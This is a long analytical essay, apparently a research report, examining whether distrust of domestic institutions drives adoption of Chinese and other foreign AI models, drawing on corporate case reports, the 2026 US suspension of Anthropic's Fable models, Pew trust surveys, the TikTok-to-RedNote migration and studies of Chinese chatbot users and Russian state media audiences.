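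| User | Chinese model or supplier | Reported reason or benefit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb and Siemens | Suppliers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek | Rising AI costs | Sataua |
| DoorDash | A Moonshot model | Better quality at a lower cost | Sataua |
| Coinbase | GLM-5.2 and Kimi | Flat spending despite growing use | The Information |
| Mozilla's technology chief | Kimi K3 | Seems "snappier" than Fable | Chan and O'Brien |
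| Thomson Reuters | A derivative of Qwen | Good results on a specialised task at a lower cost | Nolan |
| Harvey | A derivative of Kimi K3 | Better results on complex legal tasks | Nolan |

None of these companies mentions distrust of American institutions. Their public statements may not reveal their motives, since a company that resented OpenAI or Washington would have good reason to talk about cost instead. Few companies disclose that they use Chinese models, so the ones that do may not be typical. But the price gap makes their stated reasons believable. Companies also seem to choose a model separately for each task. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Sataua that a company might well use an open-source model for one task and Claude for another.

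Atalan also said that some companies run open-weight models themselves out of distrust, because they don't want to share their data with an outside supplier. The same worry can put people off Chinese models that someone else hosts. ADF Magazine (2025), which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reports that DeepSeek charges African companies about 94% less than ChatGPT. It also cites James Ong'ang'a, the founder of a Kenyan education company, who avoided DeepSeek because the Chinese government could access users' data.

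### The export controls of June 2026

Companies and governments may also fear that the country a model comes from will cut them off. Until 2026 this was mostly a hypothetical worry about American models.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

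Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which were meant to keep users from the underlying model's cyberattack abilities. It objected that the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as a further attempt to punish Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions.

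The government let a group of more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Users could still lose access again, because the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Baran, 2026). The risk also extended beyond Anthropic, since Washington had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

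The shutdown alarmed European politicians. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several who called for "sovereign AI", meaning that a country should control the models, computers and data it depends on. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The European Commission had already proposed laws to support European chips, cloud services and AI on 3 June, nine days before the order.

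Downloading an open-weight model protects a company or government from being cut off, because it can keep running the model whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides. Z.ai used this advantage to promote GLM-5.2, which it released days after the order, with the line "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". The protection applies only to the version already downloaded, because no developer has to publish the next one. People who use the DeepSeek app don't have this protection, because the company could withdraw the app just as Anthropic withdrew Fable.

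People who fear losing access to American models have alternatives besides Chinese ones. Many of the European politicians put their hopes in the French company Mistral. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, so it may have seen the problem as one with Anthropic more than with America. Paul Triolo, a consultant Gordon interviewed, expected governments and companies to consider Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere as well as Chinese open models.

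This fear is a narrow form of institutional distrust, since a French hospital that worries about losing Claude may have no complaint about Claude's political outlook. American developers are a more interesting case because their own government took the model away. Some told The Information that building products on Fable had "burned" them, and the site reports growing interest in open models for this reason as well as for their price. This comes close to showing that distrust of a domestic institution leads people to foreign models, although these developers distrust Washington to leave their tools alone rather than objecting to its values.

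### Who switched afterwards

Chinese models became more popular in the summer of 2026, but there is little evidence that the shutdown was the cause. Gordon reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of 8 June were all Chinese. The order came only that Friday evening, so they must have been popular already. Moonshot's app had more than 930,000 downloads in the week after Kimi K3 came out in July, three times as many as the week before. But Fable was back by then, and a strong new product is enough to explain the jump.

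The best data on companies come from Ramp, which tracks what its business customers spend on AI. Among those that pay for any AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open-source and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July, as Nolan reports. Two figures six months apart can't show whether the rise began before or after June, and these platforms also serve open models that aren't Chinese. Anthropic's share of business customers grew by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5%, so if its customers feared another shutdown, not many left because of it.

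Few businesses had reason to leave quickly, because Fable accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, and the company's other models had kept working. Ramp's figures also cover American businesses, while the order targeted foreigners. There are no comparable figures for companies in Europe or Asia, which had the most to fear from a second order.

### Bans on Chinese models

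Western governments have restricted Chinese models too. Italy, Denmark and the Czech Republic banned DeepSeek from government devices over data and cybersecurity concerns, according to Euronews' version of the ClickOrlando story, and Belgian officials reportedly stopped using it in December 2025. Australia, Germany and the United States have also tried to limit its use. A ban on officials' devices leaves everyone else free to use DeepSeek, so it can't be the main reason for low use in Europe, though the warnings may have put some people off.

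In July 2026, with Moonshot accused of distilling Fable to develop Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that the United States might impose more sanctions to protect American intellectual property. Chan and O'Brien describe an open letter in support of open models, signed by companies including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. By August, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were in early talks with Moonshot about hosting K3 on their cloud services, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome.

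The debate means that American companies risk losing access to both American and Chinese models. Washington might suspend an American model, as it did with Fable, or forbid companies to use a Chinese one. Downloaded weights protect a company from a suspension but not from a law against using them. According to The Information, such a law would be hard to enforce except against companies that do business with the government.

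### How much of the pattern these factors explain

Restricted access is a good explanation for DeepSeek's popularity in the countries where it is strongest. Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran and Syria are all on VPNCentral's list of countries without ChatGPT, so distrust isn't needed to explain why people there use something else. But the list is too short to cover more than about a third of the 30 countries where Chinese services passed 10% of website visits, and it doesn't include Yemen, where they reached 35.3%.

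Low incomes, limits on free American services and Transsion's phones are all plausible explanations for the rest, especially in Africa. Neither Microsoft nor RAND estimated how much of the variation these factors explain together. It is also hard to separate the possible causes by comparing countries, because the same countries tend to be poor, under American sanctions and friendly with China. The effect that Wang and Siler-Evans attribute to geopolitical alignment may partly be due to sanctions, which they did not control for. Distrust could still explain much of the difference among countries where people can use both ChatGPT and DeepSeek freely.

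A survey in those countries would have to record what phone people have and whether they pay for AI, as well as whom they trust and which chatbots they use. Researchers could use Infinix's update to measure the effect of preinstallation by comparing owners whose phones could run version 14.5 of its software with owners whose slightly older phones couldn't. The two groups probably have similar politics.

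The shutdown of Fable offers a similar test for the fear of being cut off. American and foreign customers lost the model on the same day, but the order targeted only the foreign ones. If foreign customers moved to open-weight models in greater numbers than comparable American customers after 1 July, fear of another order would probably explain the difference, because the inconvenience of the outage could not. Anthropic and the cloud companies that resell its models could check this in their sales records.

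## Which countries people trust with AI

If distrust at home leads people to foreign AI, people with little confidence in their own authorities should have more confidence in the country that a foreign model comes from. Pew's surveys can test this, but they measure only trust, not whether people adopt foreign models.

The latest survey, by Pew, polled more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. China was more trusted than either in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

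These figures cover much less of the world than "37 countries" suggests. CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) attributes the result to 12 countries and regions, and CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, has no obvious reason to understate that number. The three medians leave out rich countries, and a median of 43% means that in at least four of the seven countries, most people did not say they trusted China.

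### Why 27% in 2025 and 43% in 2026 don't show a rise

In 2025, a median of 27% of people across 25 countries trusted China to regulate AI, according to Poushter and colleagues. The 16-point rise in the median over one year does not show that trust rose by that much, because the two medians come from different sets of countries. To find a median, Pew ranks the countries by the share of people who trust China and takes the one in the middle, whatever its population. In 2025 that country was India. Sixteen of the 25 countries were rich, and trust in China was lower in most of them.

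Pew's figures for each country make it possible to work out what the 2025 medians would have been for other groups:

| Countries | Trust China | Trust the US | Trust the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, all 25 | 27% | 37% | 53% |
| 2025, the 16 high-income countries | 22% | 36% | 54% |
| 2025, the 9 middle-income countries | 39% | 50% | 42% |
| 2025, the same 9 without India and Nigeria | 39% | 35% | 36% |
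| 2026, 7 middle-income countries | 43% | 35% | 34% |

Most of the apparent rise disappears when the comparison is limited to middle-income countries. The fourth row leaves out India and Nigeria, where trust in the United States was especially high. This turns an American lead of 11 points into a Chinese lead of four and brings the medians close to those of 2026, even though the answers from the other seven countries are unchanged. At least four of the seven countries behind the 2026 medians (Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka) were not in the 2025 survey, so the choice of countries could account for the entire change.

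In 2025, China was already ahead of both the United States and the EU in the middle-income countries of Indonesia, South Africa, Argentina and Mexico, although it led the EU by only three points in Mexico.

Some of the change may still be real. Moira Fagan, a senior researcher at Pew, said that favourable views of China had climbed in many middle-income countries over the past year and probably influenced the answers about AI. Asia Times reports that opinion of China reached record highs in Colombia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Nigeria and Turkey. It also warns that Pew's headline about China's popularity depends on the sample, in which nearly half the countries are middle-income. In the Philippines, 81% of people call the United States a reliable partner and 42% say the same of China. In Pakistan, the figures are 36% and 84%. A survey of Asia could therefore rank either power first, depending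 on which of these countries it included.

To measure the change properly, Pew would have to compare the same countries in both years and interview people in the same way. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) notes that Pew has changed its interview method in several countries over time. A switch from face-to-face to telephone interviews, for example, can alter the answers by itself.

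### What trust in a regulator measures

In 2025, 61% of Kenyans trusted China to regulate AI effectively, but fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. So some Kenyans must have trusted China to regulate a technology they had never heard of, and those answers can only reflect what they think of China in general.

The same seems true of many people who do know about AI. In Turkey, 55% of those with a favourable opinion of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those with an unfavourable one. For the United States, the figures were 57% and 12%. In all 25 countries, people who liked China were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. Few of them can have studied Chinese AI law, and the question largely measures a country's popularity.

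People who are excited about AI also tend to trust all the regulators more, which has little to do with preferring one country's values to another's. In Mexico, 56% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI trusted China to regulate it, compared with 32% of those who were mainly concerned. Brazilians showed a similar gap in trust in the United States (58% against 30%).

People can like China without approving of how its government treats people. Schulman and colleagues surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. In most of these countries, people viewed China more positively than the United States. Yet a median of 26% said that the Chinese government respects the personal freedoms of its people, while 39% said this of the American government.

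Some people may trust China because it seems less likely than the United States to interfere abroad. Across 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% said that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, and 45% said the same of China, according to Asia Times. People who trust China for this reason don't necessarily accept its censorship at home, and those who choose DeepSeek might be annoyed to find that it won't discuss Tiananmen Square.

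Trust in the leadership of both the US and China fell in another international survey, reported by Ruberry (2026) in *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership*, so China's standing isn't improving by every measure.

### Countries where people trust their own government least

Pew also asked people in 2025 whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI, which makes a rough test of the distrust explanation possible. In four of the 25 countries, more people trusted China than trusted their own country:

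| Country | Trust own country | Trust China | Trust the US | Trust the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 22% | 34% | 37% | 38% |
| Argentina | 33% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 79% | 79% | 72% |
| Kenya | 54% | 61% | 62% | 58% |

Greeks, Nigerians and Kenyans trusted the United States to regulate AI at least as much as they trusted China, and in Argentina China led by only four points. People in these countries may well think that foreigners would regulate AI better than their own officials, but that gives them no particular reason to choose a Chinese model over an American one. In Japan, where only 41% trusted their own country, just 7% trusted China.

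In Pew's figures for the 24 countries other than the United States, trust in one's own country is almost uncorrelated with trust in China (r = −0.04). Trust in China is positively correlated with trust in the United States (r = 0.54, or 0.37 without Nigeria), but this correlation should be negative if people turned to China mainly because they had turned against America.

As with the traffic data, national averages can hide what happens within a country, so a better test is to compare people in the same country.

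### Supporters of populist parties

Poushter and colleagues made such a comparison in Europe, with support for right-wing populist parties as a stand-in for distrust. A "supporter" in their analysis is anyone with a favourable opinion of the party, whether or not they vote for it. In all nine countries where they found a gap, supporters were less likely than other people to trust the EU to regulate AI:

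| Party | Supporters who trust the EU | Others who trust the EU | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative for Germany (AfD) | 43% | 78% | 35 |
| Sweden Democrats | 39% | 60% | 21 |
| Fidesz (Hungary) | 45% | 65% | 20 |
| Law and Justice (Poland) | 32% | 51% | 19 |
| Reform UK | 46% | 63% | 17 |
| Vox (Spain) | 50% | 65% | 15 |
| Greek Solution | 27% | 42% | 15 |
| National Rally (France) | 38% | 52% | 14 |
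| Party for Freedom (Netherlands) | 60% | 72% | 12 |

The German gap is by far the largest, yet more than four in ten AfD supporters still trusted the EU. Supporters of the Dutch Party for Freedom trusted it more than the general public in Greece, Italy or Poland did. Party preference is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular person trusts the EU with AI.

The same voters generally trusted the United States more than other people did. This was true of supporters of 11 parties in nine countries, including the AfD, Reform UK and Vox. Pew reports no clear gap for supporters of the Sweden Democrats, although they did trust the EU less.

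Political sympathy explains this pattern better than general suspicion of people in power, because someone suspicious of all governments should distrust the American one too. Pew interviewed people between January and April 2025, around the time Donald Trump returned to office, and many of these voters liked him. The divide also extends well beyond populists. In 15 countries, people on the right trusted the United States more than people on the left did. The gap was widest in Australia, at 53% to 15%. Turkey was an exception, where the left was more trusting than the right.

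On China, Poushter and colleagues report differences by age, general opinion of China and excitement about AI, but do not report any by party or ideology. This is only weak evidence that no party gap exists. Pew may have looked for one and found nothing consistent, or it may have left the result out for another reason.

A sizeable gap could also be invisible in the national figures. In Germany, 23% of people trusted China to regulate AI. If, hypothetically, a fifth of Germans supported the AfD, and 35% of them trusted China compared with 20% of everyone else, the national figure would still be 23%. The same respondents rated the parties and answered the question about China, so anyone with the full data could calculate the real numbers.

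The 2026 survey doesn't settle the matter. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents the results by age and by whether a country is high- or middle-income, and none of the chapters is about party support. The survey also can't have repeated the whole European comparison. If Pew asked about trust in China in only 12 places and at least seven were middle-income, at most five of the ten European countries from 2025, all high-income, can have been included. Supporters of several of these parties have lost confidence in Trump since 2025, so their preference for the United States may have weakened, though that wouldn't mean they had turned to China.

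### The age gap

Age predicts trust in China better than anything Pew has published about political parties. In 19 of the 25 countries surveyed in 2025, adults under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China to regulate AI. The gap was widest in Spain, where 54% of younger adults and 21% of older adults trusted China to do so. The figures were 44% and 22% in Turkey, 33% and 16% in the United Kingdom, and 19% and 9% in the United States.

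Younger people don't necessarily distrust institutions, and there are more ordinary possible explanations for their greater trust in China. In several countries, older people were more likely to say they weren't sure, which lowers the share who trust China without raising the share who distrust it. Younger people are also more excited about AI, and people who are more excited about it tend to trust every regulator more. In ten countries, younger people also trusted the United States more than older people did. In Nigeria, for example, 82% of younger adults trusted it, compared with 65% of older ones.

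General goodwill toward China probably explains much of the rest. Pew Research Center's *Views of China by age* (2026) found that 60% of Brazilians under 35 viewed China favourably, compared with 39% of those aged 50 and over. In Mexico the figures were 70% and 44%.

The age gap makes it hard to tell whether distrust leads people to use Chinese chatbots. If young people both use new chatbots more and have less confidence in politicians, distrustful people will use DeepSeek more even if distrust doesn't influence their choice. Researchers would have to compare people of the same age.

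### From trusting a country to using its models

People can think a country's AI is excellent without trusting it. In a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First, most saw China as ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China trailed on trust (Constantin, 2026, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*). More than 90% of respondents believed AI would transform the world (Chen, 2026, *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*).

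This is compatible with Pew's 2026 result. Public First polled different countries, and Pew's medians come from seven places where China does unusually well. The questions also differed. People who doubt that a Chinese company will keep their data private may still think Beijing is good at making companies follow rules. Chen's article appeared on 16 June 2026, four days after Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its best models, so the respondents almost certainly answered before the order could affect their view of American AI.

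Opinions about which country leads in AI may not be very firm. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, a survey from late June 2026, 33% of American adults weren't sure whether China or the United States was more advanced in developing AI.

Capability may matter more than trust when people choose a chatbot. A Spanish student might think that China regulates AI badly and that DeepSeek stores too much data, but use it for mathematics homework because it is free and gives good answers. Her neighbour might admire China's government but use ChatGPT because his employer pays for it. Their answers to a survey about regulation would make him seem more likely to use DeepSeek, but a survey about use would show that only she does.

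Willingness to use a model lies between trusting it and actually using it, and depends on who runs the model. If survey researchers ask only whether people would use "Chinese AI", the answers will therefore mix objections to the model with objections to whoever hosts it.

National figures on trust and use match only loosely. In South Korea and Israel, about a fifth of people trusted China to regulate AI in 2025, and hardly anyone there uses DeepSeek, according to Microsoft's data. This fits the idea that trust affects use. But Italians trusted China about as much as the United States (33% and 32%), and Europeans still mostly use American chatbots. Nigerians trusted both countries equally, at 79%, so their answers don't indicate which country's chatbot they would choose.

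The comparison also leaves out the countries where it would be most informative. DeepSeek's largest estimated market shares outside China are in Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran and Syria. Pew included none of the five in its 25-country survey of AI in 2025 or its 36-country comparison of views of China and the United States in 2026.

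## How distrust at home can lead to a foreign product

People don't have to trust China to use a Chinese product. They may choose one to annoy their own government, or because Beijing has less power over them than the authorities at home do. Pew's questions about regulators miss such reasons, which could still make the first of the four links hold, that distrust leads to adoption. It is also possible that distrustful people reject foreign products along with domestic ones. The explanations predict different behaviour:

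| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Protest against one's own government | Use jumps after an unpopular decision, people announce their choice in public, and many leave once the dispute is over |
| A foreign state has less power over the user | People use the foreign product for secrets and for complaints about authorities at home, and a domestic one for other things |
| The foreign product is freer on domestic controversies | People use it for topics that they think domestic products suppress or avoid |
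| Sympathy for a rival of a disliked elite | People prefer products from that particular rival, for any purpose, and tend to share its outlook |
| Distrust of everything | People who have little trust in institutions at home trust foreign products less as well |

One person can have several of these motives, but only sympathy implies that the user already likes the foreign country's values. A German who asks DeepSeek about a German scandal because he thinks the newspapers are hiding it may have no sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party.

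### The move from TikTok to RedNote

The best-studied case is the move of American TikTok users to RedNote, a Chinese-language social network for posts about shopping, fashion and travel. In April 2024 the United States passed a law that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell TikTok by 19 January 2025 or lose the American market. Shortly before the deadline, Americans who called themselves "TikTok refugees" began joining RedNote. West Hawaii Today's *Chinese app RedNote gained millions of US users this week* (2025) reports Similarweb's estimate that RedNote had about 3.4 million daily users in the United States on 13 January, up from fewer than 700,000 the day before. The 3.4 million figure equals about 2% of TikTok's 170 million American users.

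RedNote was an odd choice for anyone who wanted to escape state control. The China Media Project points to the app's long record of censorship and surveillance. RedNote's administrators also told newcomers to respect Chinese law, according to Global Voices' *Can US TikTok refugees find a home in Chinese social media Xiaohongshu* (2025).

The common explanation, given in an essay in Positions Politics, is that people deliberately picked a Chinese app to mock the United States. The timing fits this explanation, and people who only wanted short videos had easier choices in English, such as Instagram and YouTube. In *Refugee, tourist, or colonizer*, Yang, Dong and Foucault Welles (2026) analysed 349 posts and also saw the move as political resistance. They found that newcomers presented themselves as victims and rebels, but also as tourists and as Americans with something to apologise for. In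 *No longer our place*, Xiao and Zhang (2025) draw on their observations of users online and their own experience, and call the migration "performative resistance".

Public posts are weak evidence of why people joined, though. Someone who joined because a friend did might present themselves as a rebel because such videos were popular. One newcomer told a student reporter that the word "refugee" had helped "ease the atmosphere" with Chinese users (The Yale Politic's *TikTok Refugees One Year After*).

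In *Digital Resilience of Cosmopolitanism*, Jing and Zhang (2026) describe a playful, mostly unpolitical kind of resistance. But 175 of their 200 posts came from the hashtag #cattax, under which newcomers shared a photo of their cat as a joking entry fee. A sample like this would make almost any migration look playful. Jing and Zhang also acknowledge that nobody has definitively explained who moved first or why.

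Politics did come up, often indirectly. According to *Rejection or Inclusion in the Emotion-Identity Dynamics of TikTok Refugees on RedNote* (2025), users compared the cost of living in the two countries, and a conversation about vet bills could turn to health care. The Yale Politic reports that many Americans were astonished at how cheap eggs were in China. These conversations might make people more sympathetic to China, but only after they had joined.

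Two other points weaken the case as an example of distrust leading people to foreign products. The refugees came from TikTok, which already had a Chinese owner, so they weren't giving up an American product for a Chinese one. And the app-analytics company DianDian Data estimates that the United States accounted for only 20% of RedNote's downloads that month, so most downloads came from places where the American law didn't apply.

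### What the survey of RedNote users measured

In *TikTok refugees*, Fan and Wang-Hai (2026) examined distrust more directly. In an online survey, they asked people who had kept using RedNote about five possible motives: the influence of other people, what they wanted from a platform, political expression, openness to other cultures, and a sense of collective identity. They also measured trust in politics and the media, as well as external political efficacy (the belief that the political system responds to people like oneself) and internal political efficacy (the belief that one can understand politics and take part in it).

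Lower political and media trust, lower external efficacy and higher internal efficacy were all associated with the emotional and perceptual sides of the migration, roughly how people felt about the move and saw it. Political expression and cultural openness were the strongest motives. Social influence and platform use had no statistically significant effect. The results fit the protest explanation well, since people who feel competent at politics but think the government ignores them have a reason to protest in some other way.

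However, Fan and Wang-Hai surveyed only people who had stayed on RedNote. They found that distrust was related to how these people experienced the move, but this doesn't show that distrustful Americans were more likely to move. To find that out, they would also have had to survey TikTok users who never joined RedNote and those who joined and left.

Surveying only those who stayed can also exaggerate the role of political motives. Suppose 90 people join as a joke and 10 for political reasons, and months later five of the first group and eight of the second remain. Politics motivated 10% of the people who joined but more than 60% of those still there to be surveyed. Social influence may have shown no effect for a similar reason, since people who joined only because others did probably left when those others left.

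### How many stayed

TikTok was down for only about 12 hours, and President Trump then postponed the ban. The number of people who left RedNote afterwards is uncertain. Similarweb estimated that its daily users in the United States fell by half within days, from 32.5 million to 16.25 million, while Sensor Tower found that average mobile users fell by only 17%, according to TechNode's *Xiaohongshu US user base plummets amid TikTok ban suspension* (2025). Similarweb's peak is hard to believe because it is almost ten times Similarweb's own figure for 13 January, and DianDian's estimates imply only about 2.6 million American downloads in all of January.

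In February, Apple and Google put TikTok back in their app stores. RedNote's downloads fell 91% over the next five days, but it still had about a quarter more daily users than before the stores removed TikTok (The Star's *Rednote fades as TikTok doubles downloads on return to iPhones* (2025)).

In *Refugees of the Digital Space*, Feng, Dong and Lei (2025) followed 1,299 RedNote accounts they identified as American refugees. These accounts published 2,106 posts on 19 January and 64 on 4 April, a fall of 97%. Many posted fewer than three times between then and June, when the researchers last collected data. The researchers counted posts, so people who kept reading without posting look as if they had left. DianDian estimates that RedNote still had more than 2.8 million daily users outside China in late October 2025, but this includes every other country and people who had used the app for years.

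If the move was a protest, a decline like this would be expected once the dispute was over. But habit could also have caused it, since people had their followers on TikTok and most couldn't read Chinese. Feng and colleagues think habit drew people back and that migrations caused by government policy tend to be unstable.

A second, much smaller wave makes it easier to tell the explanations apart. In January 2026, TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture controlled by Oracle and other investors. The app faced no imminent ban, but refugee posts on RedNote increased again, according to The Yale Politic. Some newcomers complained that American companies were monitoring their data, which fits the idea that people prefer a product whose owners have less power over them. Others just found that TikTok worked less well.

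An American named Brian said he stayed on RedNote because TikTok hid posts about Gaza. RedNote mainly censors topics that are sensitive in China, so an American may find it freer on Gaza even though a Chinese user finds it restrictive. Brian's case closely matches the third explanation, but it is only one case, and nobody has measured the size of the second wave.

### Chinese users of ChatGPT and DeepSeek

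If distrust of institutions at home leads people to foreign AI products, Chinese people with little confidence in their government should prefer ChatGPT to DeepSeek. Between February and April 2025, Huang, Jia and Pan surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both domestic and foreign AI products (*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, 2026).

Participants answered on scales from 1 to 5. The questions about institutional trust covered the government's handling of AI and the Communist Party's standing and fairness. Cognitive trust meant believing a model is competent and reliable. Affective trust was more emotional and included willingness to share one's feelings with the model and expecting it to understand. The next table gives estimated trust in each model among people whose institutional trust was one standard deviation below (low) or above (high) the average.

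| Institutional trust | Cognitive trust in DeepSeek | Cognitive trust in ChatGPT | Affective trust in DeepSeek | Affective trust in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.25 |

People with high institutional trust clearly favoured DeepSeek over ChatGPT, while those with low trust rated the two almost equally. The low-trust group also trusted ChatGPT less than the high-trust group did, as general distrust predicts. Huang and colleagues suggest that low-trust users turn toward global models because these seem more independent, but their figures don't show such a turn.

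"Low" trust here means about 2.9, just below the middle of the scale, so few respondents deeply distrusted the government, or few were willing to say so. If the trend continued in a straight line to the bottom of the scale, ChatGPT would lead by about 0.3 points on both kinds of trust, but the survey reached hardly any people with trust that low, so this is a guess. Some of the general distrust may also come from the questionnaire, because people who habitually tick low numbers will appear to distrust everything.

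Huang and colleagues also asked how often participants used each model, but their analysis is about trust. Anyone with the data could check whether distrustful people use ChatGPT more, which would test the first link much more directly.

Research on AI governance also finds a general tendency to trust or distrust. Li (2026) found in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* that people who think AI benefits society and support international cooperation have more trust in many actors, including rival countries. Pew's surveys show a similar pattern.

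For Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese models, often for reasons of national identity. A teacher said that choosing ByteDance's chatbot Doubao felt like "supporting our own team". An office worker preferred her data to stay in China because she could seek legal protection there if something went wrong, whereas she wouldn't know whom to call in the United States.

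A graduate student normally used DeepSeek because ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government, but she trusted ChatGPT more with complaints about her university because the Chinese government wouldn't find out. A lawyer preferred ChatGPT because it offered specific criticisms of the Chinese government, while Chinese models gave him stock answers when he asked about its shortcomings.

The student's choice fits the idea that a foreign state has less power over her, and the lawyer's fits the idea that a foreign model is freer to discuss domestic controversies. Twenty people from one city can't show how common either motive is. But they suggest a problem with asking which model people trust more overall, because the student might give both the same score and still choose between them deliberately every day.

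Pressure from abroad can also strengthen loyalty to domestic companies. *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* reports an experiment in which Chinese internet users became more willing to share personal data with private companies after being reminded of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. This was probably out of nationalism. Americans on RedNote were under pressure from their own government, and they sided with the foreign product.

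### Who follows Russian state media

Research on Russian state media is a useful comparison too, because some of it measured political trust. Wagnsson (2022), in *The paperboys of Russian messaging*, surveyed 3,033 Swedes in November 2020 and found that 7% got news from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik at least occasionally. This group trusted politicians, the police and the public health agency less than other Swedes did, and was more likely to support the Sweden Democrats or parties outside parliament. This is what one would expect if distrust leads people to foreign sources.

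The differences were small, however, and the audience did not trust RT and Sputnik much, rating traditional Swedish media as more trustworthy. It also followed more news of every kind, and 95% used Western foreign media such as CNN and the BBC, compared with 65% of all respondents. The most common reason for following RT or Sputnik was pleasure, which 40% gave. Wagnsson found no solid evidence that these people were strongly anti-establishment.

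Some evidence supports the sympathy explanation. RT and Sputnik users were more likely than others to agree that Sweden exaggerates the threat from Russia. But they were no more opposed than others to Sweden joining NATO, and people who sided with Russia presumably would be. The survey also can't show whether the outlets gave people these views or attracted people who already held them.

Wagnsson, Blad and Hoyle (2023), in *‘Keeping an Eye on the Other Side’*, then interviewed 43 consumers of RT or Sputnik about why they used alternative media. They sorted the answers into four types:

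- Establishment Critics prefer alternative media to mainstream media, which they consider biased or controlled.
- Media Nihilists consider all media more or less equally biased, and so read everything.
- Reluctant Consumers look for particular topics or faster news, though they think mainstream media more reliable.
- Distant Observers want to know what other people are reading, and largely reject it themselves.

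The interviews took place within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so some people may have understated how much they liked the Russian outlets. Even so, the Media Nihilists are evidence that general distrust doesn't always lead people to reject foreign products. They distrust Russian media, but no more than Swedish media, so they see no reason to avoid the Russian outlets.

The Chinese survey points the same way. People with low institutional trust had lost most of their preference for DeepSeek, although they did not favour ChatGPT. General distrust may therefore work by removing an objection to foreign products. If people trust a domestic and a foreign chatbot equally little, a small difference in price or quality can decide which one they use. Distrust would then contribute to adoption even if everyone gave price as their reason.

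### From a social network to a chatbot

People who try a foreign chatbot for political reasons might be more likely to keep using it than people who joined RedNote for those reasons. A social network is useful because other people are on it, so anyone who leaves TikTok loses an audience. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to DeepSeek loses at most some saved conversations, and can easily use both.

Protest is probably a weaker motive for using a foreign chatbot than it was for joining RedNote. People joined RedNote publicly, with a hashtag and a welcoming audience, but nobody sees which chatbot a person uses. Western bans on DeepSeek also give people less to protest against, because most cover only officials' devices.

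The wish to stay out of one's own government's reach may matter more, because people tell chatbots things they would never post online. But this doesn't necessarily require a foreign company, since an equally good American open-weight model run on the user's own computer would serve as well as a Chinese one.

Looking for a freer product also works differently with chatbots than with social media. When Brian reads about Gaza on RedNote, other users write the posts, and the company decides what to remove or promote. A chatbot writes its own answers, so a person who turns to one for an uncensored view of a domestic controversy is more directly exposed to the model's dispositions.

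Americans can still be less trusting of a chatbot when they are told it is Chinese. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports an April 2026 experiment in which 403 American adults were told that a chatbot was either American or Chinese. Before talking to it, those told it was Chinese had less trust in its intentions and integrity than those told it was American, but just as much trust in its ability to do its job. These averages could hide a minority who find a Chinese chatbot more appealing because they distrust American institutions.

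## Which chatbots anti-establishment communities use

Most people who distrust mainstream institutions probably use ChatGPT, like most other chatbot users, but they can also turn to a foreign chatbot or a domestic one with a rebellious image. The evidence is indirect because few surveys cover both trust in institutions and which chatbot people use.

### Trust in chatbots, politicians and the news

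The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public consultations on AI, surveyed 1,052 people in 68 countries. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, 28% trusted elected officials to do so, and 38% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives.

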